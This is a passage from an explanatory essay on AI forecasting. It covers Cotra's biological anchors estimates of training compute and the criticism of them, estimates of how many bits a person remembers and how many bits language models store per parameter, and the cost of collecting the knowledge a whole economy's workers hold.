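1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 samples,

or about two per parameter. The middle of her medium range for H is 8.8 hours, which is about 32,000 seconds. The total is

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

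During this training, the model would get about 660 billion subjective years of experience, nearly 50 times the age of the universe. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading.

In this formula, an error in the brain's FLOP/s nearly doubles, measured in orders of magnitude, when it carries over to training compute. A model that needs ten times the runtime compute also has ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times as many samples, and training takes 63 times as much compute. The estimates of Byrnes and of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders for running a human-level AI differ by up to seven orders of magnitude. Under Cotra's formula, a difference that large would become a difference of more than twelve orders of magnitude in training compute.

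The scaling law has also changed since she wrote. In a comment on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, posted by nostalgebraist (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that newer results had the number of samples growing in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8. For a model 100,000 times larger than those used to fit the law, this means ten times as many samples, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the horizon.

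### How long a model waits for feedback

Epoch AI defines the effective horizon length as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A cook who adds salt to a soup can taste the result immediately, but a winemaker who prunes her vines differently may have to wait years for the wine. If both need 1,000 trials to learn their craft, the winemaker needs far more experience. Next-word prediction has a short horizon, like the cook's, because each guess can be checked against the actual word immediately.

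Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She divides the range into three anchors. Keeping everything else in the example fixed, the horizon changes the result like this:

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Training FLOP from central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
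| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Going from one second to 32 years multiplies the training compute by a billion. (Cotra's medians are lower than the products because she combined a whole range of values for each input, which can give a different answer from multiplying the middle values.)

Her argument for a long horizon is about learning on the job. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person has read, yet it was less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She thinks a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples and needs a huge number of examples. But it might produce a model that has its own, better way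 of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. To find out which of two models is better at learning a profession, though, you may have to let both try for months. Natural selection had the same problem, since it took about a generation to test whether an animal was a good learner.

Cotra lists several ways around this. A supervisor can reward steps that tend to lead to good results later, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before a dentist could confirm that it helped. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of addition do from two-digit numbers to twenty-digit ones. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. This worked largely because the program's fast tactics made up for its mediocre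 overall strategy.

Most training may also go into short-horizon skills, with only a few long examples added. Suppose 999 samples out of 1,000 take one second and the last takes 10,000. The average is then

(999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11 seconds.

If a tenth of the samples were long, the average would be about 1,000 seconds. Cotra also tries a model in which some fraction of the data covers one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains covers ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows the fraction, and lowering it from 80% to 20% multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

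*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also argues that the horizon factor would be hard to estimate even if the rest of the scaling law were right. Measuring it properly would require training models of several sizes on the task, which is hard for a task like running a company.

The choice of horizon depends partly on which work AI would have to do to be transformative. Cotra thinks short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid labour, including much of customer service, where calls last a few minutes and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She is much less sure that they could do the hardest parts of science. Someone who thinks automating customer service and routine coding would be enough to transform the economy should therefore expect training to require much less compute than someone who thinks it takes an automated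 scientist, even if they agree on how much compute the brain uses.

### The genome anchor and the weights

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far less than a description of the brain's wiring would take up. Evolution selected genomes, which then grew into brains, so it never had to adjust each synapse. The genome anchor assumes that developers could find a similar shortcut. It uses the same formula as the neural-network anchors and keeps F at 10^16, but P is only 7.5 × 10^8, one parameter per byte, and H is about five years. Cotra's median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The long horizon raises the estimate, but the much smaller number of parameters lowers it by more.

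She doubts that anyone could design such a model quickly. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with about 30 in her brain-sized network. She finds it more plausible that the genome indicates how many long-horizon samples an ordinary network would need, if everything else could be learned from short ones.

Cotra also applied the idea to a smaller problem. She estimated that in 2020 it would have cost about $200 million to train an ordinary network, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, to pick up new video games as fast as a person. At that price, it made sense that nobody had done it. If the genome set the number of samples, training would have cost only a few million dollars, yet researchers had been trying to build models that learn this way without much success. This counts against the genome anchor, although the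 attempts may have failed for reasons other than compute.

| Anchor | Calculation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × 32 years × 1,000, then adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same formula, with P = 7.5 × 10^8 and H around 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Same formula as short horizon, with H around 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
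| Long horizon | Same formula as short horizon, with H around 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Animals alive × FLOP/s per animal × time since first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | None | None | 10% |

Secondhand versions of these numbers vary. For example, Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

The weights are Cotra's personal judgments. She treats the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, because it assumes that networks keep behaving as they do now and that nobody finds a shortcut. She puts the chance that this much compute or less would be enough at 80%, but says she could understand someone putting it at a third. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, even the short-horizon median would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's output that year. The medium-horizon median would have cost 3,000 times as much.

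### Why a child needs so little training

By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP as a person grows up. The median estimates from the neural-network anchors for training a brain-sized network range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, at least ten million times as much.

Byrnes highlights this by comparing the compute needed for training with the compute needed for use. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky estimates the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Cotra's medians imply a ratio of about 30 million with a short horizon and 100 billion with a medium one.

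Byrnes says he has no great explanation, beyond the fact that different algorithms are different. If that is the explanation, Cotra's method has a weakness, because her scaling law describes networks trained by gradient descent and is far off for the brain, the only general intelligence we can check it against. At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years of learning take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which two H100 chips running at full speed could do in a year. The short-horizon median would take about 300 million H100s running for the same time.

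Evolution may have done most of the training. A genome is too small to hold detailed knowledge of the world, but it might hold a very good method of learning, which evolution may have needed vast amounts of computation to find. If so, counting only a lifetime of learning leaves out most of the compute. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, has suggested instead that something the size of a brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop early only because they die. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain stores much less information than the argument requires, and that people's skills tend to level off well before the end of their lives.

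Whichever explanation is right, the existence of an efficient learner doesn't mean that anyone will soon know how to build one. Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5% because she saw no promising way to make networks learn from so much less data within a few years. She also argues that if a training run of roughly 10^24 FLOP could have produced a transformative model in 2020, some company would probably have paid the $10 million or so it would have cost. This is good evidence that nobody had the right algorithm in 2020, but weak evidence about whether somebody will find it later.

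### Whether the brain's figures apply to a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects the whole approach, mainly because different designs use computation differently, so the amount that biology used doesn't tell you how much an AI will need. Karnofsky quotes much of his criticism in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky argues that the first successful design might not have a parameter count in Cotra's sense, if an important part of it isn't a neural network. He also sees no reason to think that the brain is close to the best possible design. By his figures, its neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from the physical limit on efficiency than ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells.

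Yudkowsky also appeals to past forecasts. Around 2006, somebody showed him an estimate based on the compute used by evolution, and he dismissed it as absurdly large. Supporters of Cotra's approach can now agree that it was too large, because gradient descent needs less compute than natural selection. Yudkowsky replies that a future method will make gradient descent look just as wasteful. In 2006 he did not know that gradient descent would be the more efficient method, but he expected that someone who understood more about minds would find a better way than blind search.

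In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky answers that Cotra never assumed that transformative AI would come from 2020's methods. She argues that once developers can afford to train a giant network, somebody may do it that way or in any cheaper way found in the meantime. Similarly, if you know a road that gets you to a town in ten days, you can count on arriving within ten days, even though somebody may show you a boat that takes two. Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful because it provides this kind of bound.

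This reply works only if the approach it assumes leads to transformative AI, and Yudkowsky thinks it probably doesn't. He expected a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain, and trained with the methods of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky concedes that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but he thinks something fairly similar probably would be, given decades of work. Systems have since gone well past GPT-3, but developers also changed how they train them, so this doesn't settle what scale alone would have done.

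Yudkowsky's argument shows that the anchors, like the brick count in Carlsmith's bridge comparison, can't provide a minimum, and Karnofsky more or less accepts this. He says that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology won't find an argument in Cotra's report for changing their minds. To show that the anchors are useless as a maximum, Yudkowsky also needs his separate and more debatable claim that giant networks would stop improving.

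Cotra agrees with Karnofsky that methods that need less compute could make her estimates too high, but she expects data, testing and regulation to cause delays that a compute estimate leaves out, especially in the first few years. She therefore treats the result as a rough central estimate, not a bound. Any bound would also have to fall as algorithms improve, and according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they have been improving by about 200% per year, compared with the 30% she assumed.

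## How much one person knows, in bits

Cotra estimated that a brain-sized network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on how fast the brain computes rather than on what the network would need to know. Other researchers have tried to measure how much a person has learned, regardless of how the brain stores it, and their totals would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Turing's sixty programmers

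Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a computer would need to play the imitation game well. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought the brain probably used most of its storage for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

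He offered no derivation, so the figure is an educated guess. But he did work out how much labour it implied. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program per day, and he concluded that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 people × 1,000 digits per day × 333 days per year × 50 years ≈ 10^9 digits.

The arithmetic holds if the sixty people take only 32 days off per year, including weekends. With a more normal 250 working days, the job would take eighty people. Turing also assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but programmers are unlikely to discard none of their work.

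A company with 4,000 programmers does four thousand years of work every year, so that amount is possible. The harder problem is knowing what to write. Turing thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programming it would be easy, and he assumed teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. His plan resembles the way developers now train neural networks. It saves programmers most of the writing, but the machine still needs a source for the knowledge.

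### Landauer's memory experiments

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) bases its estimate on experiments. Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, treated memory as a communication channel from the past to the future. If you know what went in and can test what comes out, you can calculate how much information got through.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how experiments by Landauer and others measured what people remember. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took tests, which were often true-or-false or multiple-choice so that even a vague memory could help. Because an intelligent person can guess some of the answers, many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material. The difference between the two groups' scores showed how much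 the first group had remembered.

Landauer turned recognition scores into bits by imagining that the brain files each picture under a random code. Suppose people study 1,000 pictures and later wrongly claim to recognise 10% of new ones. If each code has n bits, a new picture has a probability of about 1,000 ÷ 2^n of matching one of the 1,000 codes by accident. That probability is 10% when 2^n is about 10,000, so each code has about 13 bits. If people looked at each picture for six or seven seconds, they gained about two bits per second.

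These numbers are invented, but the results are similar to the real ones. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and in 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues got 13.8 bits from a large picture-memory experiment. After dividing by study time, he found a rate of nearly two bits per second for pictures, words and music alike. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours per day, that rate gives

2 bits/s × 57,600 s per day × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 bits.

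People also forget, and Landauer used measured rates of loss as well as gain. Suppose someone gains 42 million bits per year, which is the same two bits per second, and loses 5% of the stock annually. The stock stops growing at about 840 million bits, when the annual loss equals the gain. If the loss is only 1% per year, the total reaches about 2.1 billion bits by age 70. Both totals are close to 10^9 bits. Landauer's several methods all gave totals of about that size, and Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, later used a similar figure to estimate what the whole workforce knows.

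The weakest step is extrapolating from memory experiments to a lifetime. People in an experiment are studying new material, whereas someone driving to work for the thousandth time may learn almost nothing, which would make the lifetime total too high. But people may also remember more from each picture than their answers show, because a test covers only what the experimenter thought to ask. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Landauer (1988) replied to a critique by L. Hunter in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. As the title indicates, the estimate covers only what people remember, and a brain might be able to hold far more.

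### Learning a language, and acting on what you know

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much of the total is knowledge of English, without using memory tests. For each aspect of the language, they subtracted an adult's remaining uncertainty from a learner's initial uncertainty.

| What the learner acquires | Low estimate, bits | Best guess, bits | High estimate, bits |
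|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Sentence structure | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning is a point in a 300-dimensional space. Learning a meaning takes about one bit per dimension, equivalent to the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions, so 40,000 meanings take about 12 million bits. The number of dimensions comes from earlier research on word meaning and could easily be wrong, since there is no accepted theory of what a meaning is. Their low estimate assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have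 to learn which word goes with each.

The paper's estimate for word frequency contains a small mistake. In its experiment, 251 people judged which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of their answers were right. The paper infers that people can tell apart about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. But it counts every pair from the same level as an error, although people who guess get half of those right. Correcting for this gives about two levels, or 1 bit per word, which lowers the total by 40,000 bits, a small fraction of it.

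The best guess comes to 1,900 bits per day over 18 years. At Landauer's rate, a child would need only 16 minutes per day to learn that much. The total leaves out tone of voice, accents and what people mean by an indirect remark. It also leaves out almost everything a person knows about the things that words refer to, such as a chemist's knowledge of chemistry or a lawyer's knowledge of law.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of the past century of how fast people use information, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

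At 10 bits per second, 70 years of waking life add up to about 1.5 × 10^10 bits, five times the total at Landauer's rate of two bits per second. If people could learn no faster than they act, this would be the most a person could learn in that time. However, the eyes and ears take in far more than 10 bits per second, and nobody has shown that the limit on action applies to everything people learn. The 10-bit rate makes Landauer's estimate look plausible but doesn't confirm it.

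### Why the brain has so many more synapses than bits

If each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses stored one bit, the brain could hold at least 100,000 times as much as Landauer found. Merkle also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate of 10^20 nerve impulses in a lifetime, which would matter for memory only if the brain kept a record of every impulse.

Byrnes also argues that people store much less than a count of synapses suggests, but he starts from the size of a language model. He guesses that at least 10% of the cortex mainly holds the sort of knowledge found in such a model, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he thinks it contains about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person has. That implies one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and, at the same density, ten for all of it, or about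 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, he calculates that storing ten gigabytes in 25 years would require permanently adding 100 bits every second, which seemed too fast to him.

He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes because of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text alone would take up about 3 gigabytes compressed, 24 times Landauer's total for a lifetime. If the reports are accurate, ordinary people's memories are a poor guide to how much a brain can hold. But even 100 gigabytes is less than 0.01 bits per synapse.

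Repetition probably explains much of the gap. Synapses calculate as well as store information, and Byrnes suggests that a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex probably each learn to detect edges, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Repetition also protects the brain when synapses misfire or neurons die.

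Spare capacity may also be useful. Byrnes suggests that the cortex keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain can hold far more than it needs to store. Neither suggestion has much direct evidence.

The memory experiments also left out some of what people learn. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits it takes to ride a bicycle. Such skills can last for decades. The psychologist Denis Cousineau practised finding targets among unfamiliar objects for about 70 sessions, and he had kept much of his speed when he retrained 22 years later. A nurse who can see that a patient is about to get worse may have knowledge she couldn't put into words, which a recall test would miss.

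Perceptual and motor skills could easily take up more bits than facts. Byrnes argues that programs for recognising speech, recognising images and controlling robots each compress to less than a gigabyte. One gigabyte is 8 × 10^9 bits, so a single skill of that size would be eight times Landauer's total. But reaching 10^14 bits would take more than 10,000 such skills. Skills could therefore raise the total to tens of billions of bits, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

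Jacob Cannell, who has made his own AI forecasts based on the brain's computation, agrees that the brain's information is probably much smaller than its circuits, but argues that fast and efficient circuits are never compact. A machine that thinks as efficiently as a brain may therefore need far more memory than its knowledge takes up. Byrnes doubts that the brain gains much efficiency this way. He roughly estimates that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many FLOP as the brain's language areas to do a comparable amount of thinking.

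### Converting bits into model size

Estimating how large a neural network must be to store what a person knows requires knowing how many bits each parameter can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts of the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found that they could store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

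*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 symbols, and each symbol was one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contained 704 bits. If a trained model made it possible to compress a sequence to 100 bits, the model had stored the other 604. As more sequences were added, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space didn't store anything.

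The number of bits per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test with random labels and found about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 for a small set of parameters added to a finished model, though this may be too low because training was short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4. These differences are tolerable for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

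| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10^7 | 6 million | 3.5 million |
| A lifetime's memories, from recognition and recall tests | 10^9 | 500 million | 280 million |
| The cortex, at 10 gigabytes | 8 × 10^10 | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| The cortex, at 100 gigabytes | 8 × 10^11 | 400 billion | 220 billion |
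| One bit for each of 10^14 synapses | 10^14 | 50 trillion | 28 trillion |

Cotra's network could store about 600,000 times Landauer's total for what one person knows. Knowledge alone therefore gives no reason to expect such a large network, but her estimate could still be right, since a network may need parameters for thinking as well as for storage.

A network that can store as much as a person knows may still be unable to do that person's job. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold 350 times what Landauer estimated a person remembers, yet Cotra judged it less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. This was partly because it lacked the local knowledge a particular workplace depends on.

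Storing a fact is also different from using it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could use their stored facts flexibly in other tasks, but looking up a capital city is a small part of most jobs. A pharmacist may know that two drugs are dangerous together and that a customer takes one of them, but must still connect those facts when the customer asks for the other drug. Morris and colleagues separate memorising from generalising for a similar reason. A model that has memorised a million sums stores far more bits than one that has learned to add, but it can't answer a sum it has never seen.

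The number of bits in something doesn't measure how hard it is to learn. The code of a six-digit safe contains only about 20 bits, but somebody trying combinations might need a million attempts to find it. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that sentence structure takes just 697 bits, but a child has to find the right system among about 10^210 possibilities. Knowledge that amounts to few bits can therefore still take an enormous amount of training to acquire. In 1988, Merkle concluded from Landauer's result that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

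## How much an economy knows, and what it costs to collect

Landauer's estimate of about 10^9 bits covers one person. Machines that did all paid work would have to draw on what billions of people know. Matt Mahoney, who developed the PAQ series of data-compression programs, recalls in *The Future of AI* that in 2013 he put the price of automating human labour at $1 quadrillion, or a thousand trillion dollars. Most of that was for collecting a billion bits from each person at the speed people can speak or type.

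### Eleven years of dictation

The amount to collect is

knowledge per person × number of people × share of it that others do not hold.

Mahoney gave figures for the time and money in a mailing-list exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *The future of AGI* (Mahoney and Goertzel, 2019). People communicate at about 150 words per minute, and the world pays $87 trillion per year for work that machines can't do. By the same count that gave a fast typist 10 bits per second, 150 words per minute is 12.5 bits per second. Dictating everything one person knows would therefore take

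10^9 bits ÷ 12.5 bits per second = 8 × 10^7 s ≈ 22,000 hours,

or 11 years of full-time work. If every worker did this, the cost would be 11 years of the world's pay:

11.1 years × $87 trillion per year ≈ $970 trillion.

These inputs reproduce Mahoney's 2013 total if nobody's knowledge overlaps with anybody else's, though he may have calculated it differently. They overstate the cost of labour because $87 trillion was roughly the whole world's output at the time, including profits and rents. Counting only wages would cut the total by about half.

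People share much of what they know, and a machine only has to learn a shared fact once. Here is the same calculation for Mahoney's seven billion people with two lower values for the unshared part.

| Share that others do not hold | Bits to collect | Dictation per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 × 10^18 | 11 years | $970 trillion |
| 10% | 7 × 10^17 | 1.1 years | $97 trillion |
| 1% | 7 × 10^16 | 6 weeks | $9.7 trillion |

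The project would be hopeless if the share were 100%, but at 1% it would cost about a ninth of one year's pay and would be an excellent investment if it automated all work. Nobody has measured the share, so we can't use the formula to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The share is also hard to define. Suppose 1% of what a nurse knows is hers alone, she shares another 9% with nine colleagues on her ward, and millions of people know the remaining 90%. The ward's knowledge isn't unique to anyone, but somebody still has to supply it once. Each of the ten nurses should therefore count for a tenth of it:

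1% + 9% ÷ 10 + almost nothing = 1.9%.

Counting only what she alone knows would miss nearly half of what the machine has to collect from her.

Workers also keep learning, so their knowledge has to be collected repeatedly. At Landauer's rate, a person gains 42 million bits per year, which would take 930 hours to dictate, almost half of a working year. If only 1.9% of that is new to the machine, dictating the new part would take about 18 hours per year, less than many people spend in staff training.

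### Software, hardware and a network of specialists

Mahoney treats software and hardware as the other two components of the cost. He says that programmers have written about ten lines of code per day since 1950, and that human DNA holds as much information as 300 million lines. Writing that many lines would take 120,000 person-years at 250 working days per year. At $100,000 per person-year, the software would cost $12 billion, a tiny fraction of the cost of the knowledge.

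The hardware requirement is much larger. He estimates that a brain performs 10^25 operations in a lifetime. Over 80 years, that is 4 × 10^15 per second, four times Carlsmith's central figure. Machines equal to seven billion brains would need about 3 × 10^25 operations per second.

Mahoney also thought that transistors used a million times as much energy per operation as the brain. If so, these machines would use over a thousand times as much energy as the whole world does now. He was too pessimistic about chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so it uses about 700 times as much energy per operation as his figure for the brain, if one FLOP counts as one of his operations. Even so, enough H100s to match seven billion brains would use about as much energy as the whole world does now.

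In a 2011 discussion, Mahoney proposed collecting the knowledge through a network of many specialised programs, rather than by asking everyone to dictate for years. A user would post a message to a public pool, and the network would pass it to people or machines with knowledge of the subject. People who gave useful answers would build a reputation, and they could then charge advertisers to have their messages ranked higher. He expected designing the network to be a tiny job compared with supplying the knowledge and the computers. He likened the design work to writing the first versions of the Web's protocols, which he said took one person six weeks, and the rest to building the Web itself.

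This design would cut the cost in a way the formula leaves out, because people would supply only what somebody asked about, and much of what people know has no bearing on paid work. A warehouse worker might have to explain the sticking door but never his opinions about football.

### Cyc and the price of typing knowledge in

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give machines common sense. His staff wrote down in formal logic facts that adults take for granted, such as that a mother is older than her children. Lenat hoped that once Cyc had enough of these facts, it could learn most of the rest by reading on its own.

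In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements, roughly a hundred times as many entries as he forecast. People had spent well over 1,000 person-years on it, at least three times his estimate. The comparison is a little unfair to him because many of the entries are simple facts, which take less work than rules. But the work still wasn't finished, and Cyc never came to read on its own, as Lenat had hoped it would.

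How much knowledge did all this work collect? Cyc had about 1.5 million terms by then, and picking one of them takes about 20 bits. If a typical statement connects three terms, it contains about 60 bits, and the whole collection contains

24.5 million × 60 bits ≈ 1.5 × 10^9 bits.

This is only one and a half times Landauer's total for one person. Someone speaking at 12.5 bits per second could dictate it in about 16 working years, so writing it in logic took at least 60 times as long. Real statements are more predictable than this calculation assumes, so they contain fewer bits and the gap is even wider. Mahoney's price depends on a machine that already understands ordinary speech. Collecting everyone's knowledge by Lenat's method would cost tens of quadrillions of dollars.

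Common sense should also be the cheapest kind of knowledge to collect, since nearly everyone has it and it only has to be recorded once. Cyc's history suggests that even common sense is too expensive to enter by hand.

### What machines can learn from recordings

Goertzel, who led the OpenCog AI project, told Mahoney that the dictation limit made no sense. He pointed out that face-recognition programs had learned much faster than 150 words per minute by taking in huge numbers of photos at once. He predicted that AI would learn from the Web the same way once programs could handle language well enough.

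Five days later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Reading it all aloud nonstop at 150 words per minute would take a century. Language models have since learned most of the common sense that Lenat's staff were typing in, without anyone writing it out for them.

Goertzel was therefore right about knowledge that people have already recorded. The speed of speech doesn't limit how fast a machine can learn it, and nobody has to be paid to repeat it. He also called Mahoney's factor of seven billion an upper bound. Mahoney had argued that a machine would need the intelligence of a whole civilisation before it could improve itself, but Goertzel thought a system designed to improve itself could do so with much less.

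But a program can read a web page only if somebody has written it. The face-recognition programs learned quickly because people had already taken the photos and put them online, whereas no website lists which of a particular warehouse's suppliers deliver late. Goertzel's objection therefore supports a lower estimate in the table, but not zero. If 90% of what workers know is already recorded and the other 10% isn't shared between workers, collecting that 10% by dictation would still cost $97 trillion.

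Machines can also learn from recordings of people at work, which cost far less than dictation because the worker doesn't have to stop working. A call centre that records its calls captures what its agents say almost for free. But recording rare events is slow. If a boiler fails once every five years, a camera beside it may have to run for five years to capture one failure. Watching 5,000 similar boilers would capture about 1,000 failures per year, but wouldn't help with a fault that only one boiler has.

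Some of the knowledge that future work requires doesn't exist yet. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that scientists have to make discoveries and collect new observations. If language models had to run experiments or act in the world to improve, their progress would slow. According to the post, no such slowdown had appeared by then, although most of the evidence came from software engineering.

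Mahoney used medicine as an example. He wrote that the cost of developing a new drug doubles every nine years, partly because researchers have to test drugs on people. Goertzel expected accurate simulations of biology to solve this problem, and he considered it an obstacle to biology rather than to AI. That is fair if the goal is to build a capable machine, but automating a drug company's work includes running the trials, which an AI can't shorten by reading faster.

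### Dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy runs on could never be collected in one place. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) places his argument in a dispute with Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that the board could never get the information, because so much of it was "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was knowing that a ship or truck was about to travel half empty.

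A dispatcher can report in a few seconds that a truck has room, so the fact contains very little information. But thousands of dispatchers know thousands of such facts, and most are useless by the next day. Even a thorough one-off collection would soon be out of date, so collecting this kind of dispersed knowledge requires a continuous feed from every workplace.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out a different problem, that "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and the nurse who can see that a patient is about to get worse has it. Paying her to dictate for longer wouldn't capture it, so we can't use Mahoney's formula to estimate the cost of collecting it. Some other method might collect it cheaply, or it might be impossible to collect.

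Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is making both kinds of knowledge easier to collect. Programs can turn old paper records into searchable text. They can infer tacit skills from data such as transcripts of conversations or records of where experts look. They can also find patterns that no person knew, for example in card fraud. A shopkeeper may once have known more than any distant executive about which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now analyse detailed records from its tills.

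One study they cite, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, tested this on about 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant trained on past conversations suggested replies to them. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and most of the benefit went to the less experienced ones. The assistant seems to have picked up some of what the best agents knew without anyone asking them to explain it. Customer support suits this method unusually well because nearly everything an agent does ends up in the transcript.

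A firm can sometimes do without the local knowledge. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program that relied on forecasts of customer numbers to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The forecasts replaced the manager's sense of when the shop would be busy, so nobody had to extract it. Adding up everything that workers know may therefore overstate the knowledge machines need to do the same work.

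Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss where collecting knowledge may fail. People still read facial expressions and tones of voice that no record contains. Machines that learn from past data also have few examples of rare cases. Radiologists know about unusual conditions that may hardly appear in a program's training data, and missing one can be dangerous. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

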